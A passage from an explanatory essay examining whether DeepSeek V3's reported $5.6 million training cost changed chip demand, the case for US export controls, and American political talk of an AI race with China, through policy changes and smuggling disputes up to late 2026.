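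Efficiency probably helped create some of that demand, which makes the two causes hard to separate. An agent that uses millions of tokens on a task is worth running only if tokens are cheap. A large buyer can also expect to save computation and still want more of it. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, Fitzgerald reports. In the same results, it raised the lower end of its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion.

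Investment had also been growing rapidly before DeepSeek attracted attention. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* put the growth in capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 70% a year since that release in March 2023. In February 2026 it projected that the five would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Spending should have dropped below the earlier trend if V3 had sharply reduced the need for chips, or risen well above it if V3 had set off a burst of new demand. Neither had happened by early 2026, so the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek made little difference to total investment, as one would expect if V3's low cost was close to what the normal rate of progress would produce.

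The shortage makes chip sales an even poorer guide to elasticity. If Nvidia sells everything its suppliers can make, its revenue depends on production and prices, so a moderate fall in demand would not show in the sales figures. The figures do rule out a fall large enough to leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

### Profits from selling models

An investor could have been right to worry about AI companies' profits but wrong to expect chip sales to fall. If anyone can soon match a leading model at a fraction of its cost, the companies that train models may struggle to earn back their spending, even while chip sales boom.

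Some evidence suggests that cheaper training could reduce chip sales. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, and that a leading model usually held first place on OpenRouter for only a few months. Evans thinks companies that sell models are becoming low-margin commodity suppliers, even though computing power has been scarce since 2022. But traffic to the four American companies' closed models grew 39-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their market share fell sharply. Taboga compares this with free software in the 1990s, which took profits from some sellers but made computing cheaper, increasing demand for everything used alongside it.

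Jeffrey Emanuel had also warned that Nvidia would face competition from its customers' own chips. That competition should reduce Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products. The margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, slightly higher than a year earlier, so this effect was not yet visible.

Weak profits from AI could eventually reduce chip sales by leaving companies less able to pay for chips. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Reinicke reported in January 2026 that investors already feared companies were building too much and doubted OpenAI could pay for the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure it had committed to. These doubts are about whether companies can keep paying for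 so much computing, whereas the fear in January 2025 was that they would not need it.

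## Did the figure show that chip export controls had failed?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure did not show that US export controls on chips had failed. The type and number of chips used to train V3 are better evidence about the controls than the cost. They show that the first version of the controls had a gap, which the US government had already closed by the time V3 came out. But they cannot show whether controls could stop Chinese companies from building much larger fleets of chips, or how DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

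### The rules before DeepSeek became famous

The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia complied with the first rules by selling China the H800, which had slower links between chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that Anthropic noticed "quite early" that developers could work around the slower links when training models. In October 2023 the department banned the H800 under new rules that were harder to evade in this way. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is inefficient for training models but good at running them.

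The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a rule on worldwide chip sales on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on chips and added one on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. The rule came five days before DeepSeek released R1, so it was not a response to the public argument about DeepSeek.

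DeepSeek's reported chips came from different stages of this history. The first row of the table is DeepSeek's own statement, and the other three rows are SemiAnalysis's estimates, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

| Chip | Reported number | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until the first controls |
| H800 | About 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | No |
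| H20 | About 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 |

In his essay on export controls, Amodei concluded that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". Both statements could be true if Nvidia meant only DeepSeek's published work, because DeepSeek reported using H800s for V3. Amodei also suggested to ChinaTalk that H20s might have helped produce R1, since reinforcement learning involves running the model many times. DeepSeek later reported R1's training in H800 hours, so the main runs probably used few or no H20s.

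### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Some critics thought the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who studies Chinese technology regulation, wrote in the Financial Times that China's efficiency gains were "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". She argued that the United States had accidentally spurred Chinese innovation. Kahn quoted her article in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025) and reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, had made similar arguments on his blog.

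DeepSeek's papers partly support Zhang's argument. Several of the company's techniques made up for the H800's slow links, and its engineers blamed regulation for the size of their cluster.

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which adds communication between chips, so slow links between chips are a reason to avoid it. A general shortage of chips could still have pushed DeepSeek towards the design, but so could a wish to save money, which American companies share. Amodei wrote that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated.

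It is also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. If SemiAnalysis was right about the 20,000 H800s and H100s, DeepSeek could have done almost ten training runs the size of V3's at once, though it needed many of those chips for experiments and serving users. Amodei guessed that the whole fleet of 50,000 was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. V3, released five months later, probably closed part of that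 gap, but his remarks still suggest that he would have bought more chips if he could.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, explained on a podcast why any developer would want more chips. In comments that Kahn quoted, he said that more computing power allows more training, more experiments, and more attempts at each question when people use the model. A company that uses chips efficiently can do all of this too, and it gets more out of each extra chip.

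Showing that the controls backfired would require comparing DeepSeek with a hypothetical DeepSeek that could buy H100s freely. If the controls halved its supply of chips, for example, they backfired only if the pressure led it to methods that more than doubled its compute efficiency and that it would not have found otherwise. Even then, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too. The $5.576 million cost of one training run is not evidence about any of this, because it would be the same whether or not the controls had forced DeepSeek to economise.

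### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same model, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that developers spend whatever they save through efficiency on training better models. He expected this to continue until someone built AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he thought would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

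He wrote that several American companies would have that many chips, but that it was unclear whether China would. If it did, both countries would have AI capable of very rapid advances in science and technology, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time, and might keep that lead because AI systems can help build better ones.

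Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, far too late for its own chips to fill the gap. He did not think smuggling would fill it either, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He said that the controls "were never really designed" to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

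He also had a safety argument. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down to check that its systems were safe without falling behind. A country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its systems safe. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the lead without requiring the leader to go faster.

V3's published figures are weak evidence about whether chip export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, about 0.2% of a million. It could have done so whether a policy meant to prevent fleets of a million chips was working perfectly or about to collapse.

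Amodei's account of the controls' purpose is also convenient for someone defending them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the purpose more broadly, as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI models. By that standard, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American models was a setback. V3 in particular counts against the 2022 rules, because it showed that slower links between chips were not much of an obstacle to a skilled team.

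Efficiency affects Amodei's argument in two ways. If both countries adopt a 10x multiplier, each chip does ten times as much for either of them, and a country with twenty times as many chips still has a twentyfold advantage. Blocking a chip then denies China more than it did before, as Amodei argued. But if the danger lies in reaching some fixed level of ability, the multiplier lets a much smaller fleet reach it, and controls can only delay that. The delay is easy to calculate if both sides have equally good methods:

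delay in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency improves 4x a year, as Amodei estimated, a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth two years of progress. At 10x a year, it would be worth only 1.2 years. The claim that cheap training undermines the controls is therefore partly right, because faster progress in efficiency makes a given shortage of chips less effective. But V3 would strengthen that claim only if it showed that efficiency was improving faster than people in the field had assumed, and Amodei's comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that it was not.

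The American lead has stayed well under two years. In January 2025, Amodei judged V3 to be level with American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI estimated that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies led the open-weight group that summer. At 4x a year, a four-month lead amounts to only a 1.6-fold advantage. The controls may still have held China back, since nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them.

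### Was it too early to tell?

Others thought it was too soon to judge the policy by V3. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued in late January 2025 that Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips that they had built before the restrictions took hold. American companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. He expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres.

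DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and chips bought before a ban keep working for years. According to Amodei, DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. V3 therefore shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the first export rules allowed, and almost nothing about the October 2023 rules.

Of the three positions, this one relies least on the published figure. Its weakness is that defenders of the controls can always say the effect has not arrived yet, unless they also specify what would count as failure and by when. Heim's version does imply a test, because if it is right, Chinese developers should have run into trouble as their older chips became outdated. There was some evidence on this by 2026, but the rules had changed several times by then.

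### US chip policy after January 2025

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators at his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls to get Nvidia's chips, and that this had to end. However, officials gave other reasons for the decisions that followed.

| Date | Step | Did officials cite DeepSeek or its cost? |
|---|---|---|
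| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Not in the reason given to Nvidia, which was possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the worldwide rule | No; industry and allied governments had objected to the rule |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia it will license the H20 | No; officials spoke of trade talks and of keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
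| January 2026 | Commerce agrees to consider sales of the H200 | Not in the rule's explanation |
| September 2026 | Security agencies publish an advisory on distillation | Yes, both |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies | Not in its announcement |

In January 2025, Amodei called for a ban on the H20 because reasoning models need a lot of computing power when they run, and the chip is good at providing it. The US restriction on H20 sales to China that April was the step closest to what he had asked for, but it lasted three months. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawmakers had pointed to DeepSeek when they pressed for tighter rules, so DeepSeek may well have influenced the April decision. But the government reversed that decision without any new evidence about what DeepSeek's training had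 cost.

The H200 decision went further, because the H200 is a better chip than the H800 that DeepSeek had used. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a decision on each application. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, adds that the sales carried a 25% tariff.

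The rule also capped shipments of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, so the limit would rise with American sales. Once American customers had bought two million units of a chip, the cap would allow a million for China, the quantity Amodei most wanted to prevent. The bureau could still refuse individual licences. It said the policy was meant to preserve American technological superiority and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Like Amodei's policy, it concerned relative numbers of chips, but its limit was far more generous.

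In June 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China needed a licence for advanced chips. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, described a period in which exporters were unsure which requirements the government was enforcing. Part of the confusion came from the worldwide rule of January 2025, which remained formally in place for a year and a half after the government stopped enforcing it.

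The rule of November 2026 removed most of it. The rule also restricted Chinese companies' renting of American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older controls had left open. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get one.

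The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H800s. If a foreign data centre rented a cluster like the one that trained V3 to a Chinese company, it would be at 2.7 times the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security was evidently worried about clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, not only fleets of millions. V3 would have been a good argument for such a low threshold, but the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) doesn't mention the model or its cost. It presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around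 existing limits on shipments.

A smuggling scandal seems to have been the immediate cause of the rule. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that called the rule the latest sign that the affair around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was influencing government policy.

### Restricted chips in China

The affair concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his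 ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed, but was back in his post by early December.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

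Enforcement of the controls has also become a political dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported accusations from unnamed insiders and said that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI as their cases stalled. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. If the accusations are right, Chinese companies got restricted chips partly because officials did not enforce the rules, which is a different failure from the one people inferred from V3's cost.

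Technical evidence that DeepSeek itself has used restricted chips comes from its published models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue, looked for traces of the hardware in the parameters of open-weight models. Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Faint traces of those numbers survive training. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for one that would reproduce them.

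The method matched V3 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. It matched DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, to the newer Blackwell generation, along with recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporters need a US licence to ship Blackwell chips to China, and the US government has not reported granting one. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. Its search is large enough that chance alone would be expected to produce a match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models matched to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

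The match is therefore hard to dismiss, but DePue sets out its limits. It identifies the type of chip that created the starting numbers, and the inference that the same chips did the training is reasonable but unproven. It does not show that anyone broke the law or where the chips were, so DeepSeek may have rented them abroad. It also does not distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it neither confirms nor refutes DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on the permitted H800.

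Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of the clusters from each model's size and training data. DeepSeek's larger V4 model would have needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 2,000 to 3,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, though this check relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens.

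These findings change how all three positions from 2025 look. The idea that scarcity helped Chinese developers now seems weaker, because several switched to better chips as soon as they could, even though they had learned to work without them.

Later evidence only partly supports Amodei's position. He had written that DeepSeek's varied collection of chips showed that the controls were "actually working and adapting", because a company with free access would have had only H100s. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek released models that appear to have been trained on chips two steps beyond what it was allowed to buy in 2025. His claim about quantity still holds, since the few thousand chips used in each run are well within the number he expected smugglers to obtain. But those runs produced models close to the leading American ones, so a policy that only prevents anyone from amassing a million chips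 may not prevent what he was worried about.

He was also less concerned about rented chips, since a provider can cut off access at once, though he conceded to ChinaTalk that the customer keeps any model it has already trained. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Nobody had to hide the purchase if the chips stayed in Malaysia.

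Heim's test never took place cleanly. Some Chinese companies apparently avoided it by replacing their old chips with restricted ones. Others, including Zhipu, seem to have managed with Hopper chips. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. Its success suggests that older hardware was a smaller handicap than supporters of the controls had hoped, although its Hopper chips could have been H200s or smuggled H100s.

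### The distillation advisory of September 2026

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, addressed the $5.6 million figure in a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. They called DeepSeek's published training cost "misleading" because it left out the "true cost" of data obtained in this way.

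The accusation had been made repeatedly that year. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and national security publication Just Security. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a similar charge from the White House in April. According to TechRadar, the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

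The agencies' advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released both models, so they could not have been used to train the original V3, which cost $5.576 million. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and came out early enough, but the agencies don't say how much of their output DeepSeek used, or for which version.

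The size of the missing "true cost" also depends on what the agencies meant by cost. If they meant the price of buying the data, a billion tokens of o1's output would cost $60,000 at OpenAI's price, and DeepSeek would have had to buy about 93 billion tokens to double V3's published cost. The real price was probably lower, since the agencies describe companies saving money by sharing subscriptions. If the agencies meant what American companies had spent to build the models that produced the data, the sum is far larger, but DeepSeek did not pay it and would have had no reason to include it in a table of its own GPU hours.

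If DeepSeek did train V3 on a substantial amount of American output, some of the computation behind the model took place in American data centres, where OpenAI trained and ran the models that DeepSeek copied from. V3 would then be weaker evidence that scarcity had produced a uniquely efficient way to train, because some of the saving would have come from OpenAI's earlier work. It would also weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone, because a company can get a model's outputs without importing any hardware. Axios quoted a partial answer from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation.

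## How did the figure enter talk of an AI race with China?

The figure entered mainly through the stock market. The claim of cheap training probably helped set off the sell-off of 27 January 2025, which brought DeepSeek to the attention of politicians who don't read technical reports. Most of them then argued from other facts, chiefly that the company was Chinese and that its app sent users' data to China. President Trump was the exception, as he talked mostly about the low cost and thought it was good news.

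### What the main statements rested on

The race talk began the day before the crash. On Sunday 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", comparing it to the Soviet launch of the first satellite. Hetzner (2025) reported the comment the next morning in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. On 24 January Andreessen had praised R1 as a breakthrough and, because it was open source, a gift to the world. He did not mention cost in either post. His venture capital firm did in February, when it introduced a podcast by Steven Sinofsky and Martin Casado and listed "an alleged $5.6m cost" among the reasons for the Sputnik talk, along with R1's performance, its free licence and its origin in a hedge fund.

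On the day of the crash, Trump told House Republicans in Miami that he had been reading about a Chinese company with a "much less expensive method" of AI (The Singju Post, *President Trump's Speech at the House Republican Conference*, 2025). He called this positive because American companies could use the method too and get the same result for less money, but added that nobody really knew whether it was true. He then called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Nolan (2025), in *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a 'wake-up call'*, reported both this warning and his positive remarks. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more hostile at the same event, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

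A reader can test how much a statement depended on the published cost by asking whether its argument would still work if DeepSeek had reported $560 million, a hundred times as much.

| Date in 2025 | Statement | What it mainly rested on | Would it work at $560 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Andreessen's post | Capability | Yes |
| 27 January | Trump's speech | Low cost, then competition with China | Mostly not |
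| 29 January | Curtis and Lutnick at the Senate hearing | Chinese origin, alleged theft | In part |
| 29 January | Hawley's bill | Chinese origin, data | Yes |
| Early February | Warren and Hawley's letter | Chinese access to American chips | Yes |
| 13 March | OpenAI's submission to the White House | Chinese origin, a narrowing lead, data security | Yes |
| 16 April | House China committee's report | Data security, censorship, alleged copying, chips | Yes |

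Cost was decisive only for Trump. He gave no figure, and any sum far below what American companies were spending would have made the same point. Ben Thompson had published his check of DeepSeek's GPU hours that same day, which at least partly answered Trump's doubt.

Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, treated the low cost as a sign of wrongdoing. At his confirmation hearing, Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he was sceptical that China had really built AI "cheaper and better" than the United States. Lutnick replied that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it", according to a transcript from Curtis's office. Asia Times reported that Lutnick said DeepSeek could build models "dirt cheap" because it had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and taken data from Meta's open platform.

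Neither reason explains a low cost. Buying more chips raises a company's spending. Meta gives its Llama models away, so using them need not involve theft, and V3 has a very different design from the dense Llama model that outsiders compared it with. But the policy Lutnick wanted did not depend on a precise account of the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) quoted his demand that China "stop using our tools to compete with us", and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he wanted tariffs to back export controls.

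In other statements the cost mattered little. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China on the day of the hearing. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), describes DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model". But his argument, that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually work against the United States, did not depend on the model's low cost. Days later he joined Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, in a letter about chips. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and stressed the large stock of chips it had needed, rather than how little it had spent.

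In OpenAI's submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, did not mention the training cost. He also played down R1's abilities, describing them as at best equal to those of several American models. He wrote that R1 mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition" and showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

He then used the competition to support requests that would help OpenAI. He asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, citing 781 state AI bills that year, and to protect their right to train on copyrighted material. He argued that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not. But DeepSeek has not published V3's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was copyrighted. Lehane acknowledged that the proposals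 came from or updated OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, which the company had published on 13 January, a week before R1 came out.

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled". A month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) concluded from corporate records that Liang Wenfeng controlled the company. The committee also described significant links to the state through a subsidised innovation district in Hangzhou, state-linked hardware distributors and a government-backed laboratory.

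The committee also made its case without the $5.6 million figure. It took its estimate of 60,000 chips from the SemiAnalysis article that had disputed the figure, and it reported that DeepSeek started with $420 million in funding, but it compared neither number with the published cost. In its recommendations, the committee presented low cost as a commercial threat, describing a Chinese plan to win market share with cheap open-source models.

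The committee's data-security concerns applied to people using DeepSeek's own service, but not to companies that downloaded R1 and ran it on their own computers. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, the app sent chat histories, device details and typing patterns to China. Researchers had also found code in the login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States, though the committee conceded that the extent of any data transfer was unconfirmed. The committee also complained that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive subjects in 85% of cases. This problem can affect downloaded copies too, because the company built some of the bias into the model.

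These seven statements are a small and prominent sample. The $560 million test also can't show what first caught a speaker's attention. Hawley's release mentioned the plunge in technology shares. Without that plunge, he might not have introduced a bill about Chinese AI that week, even though his arguments for it did not depend on cost.

### Bills and device bans

Hawley's bill was much broader than a ban on an app on government phones. It would have banned AI technology imports from China and exports to it, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. According to TechInformed (2025), an American who downloaded R1 could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and a company could have faced a fine of $100 million.

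*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argued that Hawley's bill would damage American AI instead of protecting it. The training cost strengthens that argument. If DeepSeek's published methods save computation, American researchers gain from studying its models and testing improvements on them, and the bill would have made that a crime. The bill also contradicted Trump, who had said two days earlier that American companies would use the cheaper method too.

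| Measure | Main ground | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill, January 2025 | Chinese origin | Not enacted by April 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| Device bans in Texas, New York and Virginia, January and February 2025 | Data security | Took effect on state government devices |
| Device bans in Australia and Taiwan, February 2025 | Data security | Took effect for government bodies |
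| Italy's order against the app, January 2025 | Privacy | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
| South Korea's halt to new downloads, February 2025 | Privacy | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
| Bill to ban DeepSeek on US federal devices, February 2025 | Data security | Congress did not pass it that year, but adopted a narrower ban for the Pentagon |
| House committee's proposed ban on federal purchase and use of Chinese models, April 2025 | Security, market share | The Pentagon ban covered part of it |
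| OpenAI's request for protection from state AI laws, March 2025 | Competition with China | The Senate rejected a freeze on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025; Trump ordered legal challenges to them that December |

Hawley's bill had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the House when Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) described it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in its entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

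The device bans succeeded because they were familiar and easy to impose. Governments had already done the same to TikTok, and most could act by administrative order. The annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and High-Flyer from its systems. All of these bans would have made as much sense if V3 had been expensive to train.

The House committee asked for limits on the H20 chip, which the government imposed that April and dropped in July. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* noted that the committee also wanted officials to prepare in case controls failed.

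In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had given technical support to DeepSeek, whose products the Chinese military later used, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Reuters reported that his letter quoted V3's training figure of 2.788 million GPU hours from an internal Nvidia document. Moolenaar used the figure as evidence of how much Nvidia's engineers had helped. His argument depended on the figure being accurate, whereas politicians in 2025 had doubted DeepSeek's claim of cheap training.

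### China's response

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before American investors did. On 20 January, the day R1 came out, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on the government's plans for the year. After the crash, DeepSeek became a source of national pride in China. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek's work might affect the nation's destiny. The House committee cited a finding by the research firm Graphika that social media accounts linked to the Chinese state had amplified and celebrated the model.

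Liang also attended Xi Jinping's meeting on 17 February with the heads of private companies, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. It was Xi's first such meeting since 2018. Liang's invitation signalled official favour, but it is weak evidence that China's government was responding to American talk of a race. The meeting was for private business as a whole, after regulators had spent several years cracking down on technology companies, and the other guests included makers of cars, phones, robots and animal feed.

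Chinese officials mostly responded to the bans and the export controls. On 6 February a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, denied that China makes companies collect or store data illegally, and accused other governments of politicizing trade and technology. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that innovation follows wherever others try to suppress it. Like the American critics of the controls, he was making a point about scarcity. A low training cost supported that point but wasn't necessary to it. By then the authorities were reportedly treating DeepSeek's staff as a national asset, and The Information reported that some could no longer travel abroad freely.

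### How good is the Sputnik comparison?

In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, told the story of Sputnik 1 as one with a happy ending. The satellite, which went into orbit on 4 October 1957, weighed 184 pounds and did little except send out beeps. In Rampell's account, the scare it caused led to an expensive crash programme, and by 1969 Americans had walked on the moon.

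The Sputnik comparison fits the surprise that DeepSeek caused. In both cases a rival did something Americans had assumed it couldn't do, and Zakaria's *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* calls that assumption hubris. Ordinary people could check the achievement themselves by picking up Sputnik's signal on a radio or trying DeepSeek's app. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, because the Soviet Union had announced its plan to launch a satellite beforehand, and DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month before the crash.

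But R1, unlike Sputnik, wasn't the first of its kind. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before R1, whereas the United States had no satellite in orbit until almost four months after Sputnik. The rocket that launched Sputnik could also have carried a nuclear warhead to an American city, which gave the fear a military basis. The Soviet government kept the rocket's design secret, while DeepSeek gave R1 away and described its training.

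Zakaria thought DeepSeek was in some ways a bigger shock than Sputnik, because few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, and because DeepSeek is a private company. His point about China's economy is fair, but it also makes a government crash programme a stranger response. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

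The training cost also fits poorly with the Sputnik comparison, because the United States responded to Sputnik by spending more. If a team can match the leaders for $5.6 million, the natural lesson is that everyone can spend less, and Trump drew that lesson. Someone who wants a crash programme has to argue, as Amodei did, that savings per model make it worth building much larger models.

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. Washington did nothing on that scale after DeepSeek. Trump had already revoked President Biden's AI regulation, and the executive order that led to his AI Action Plan was dated 23 January, four days before the crash.

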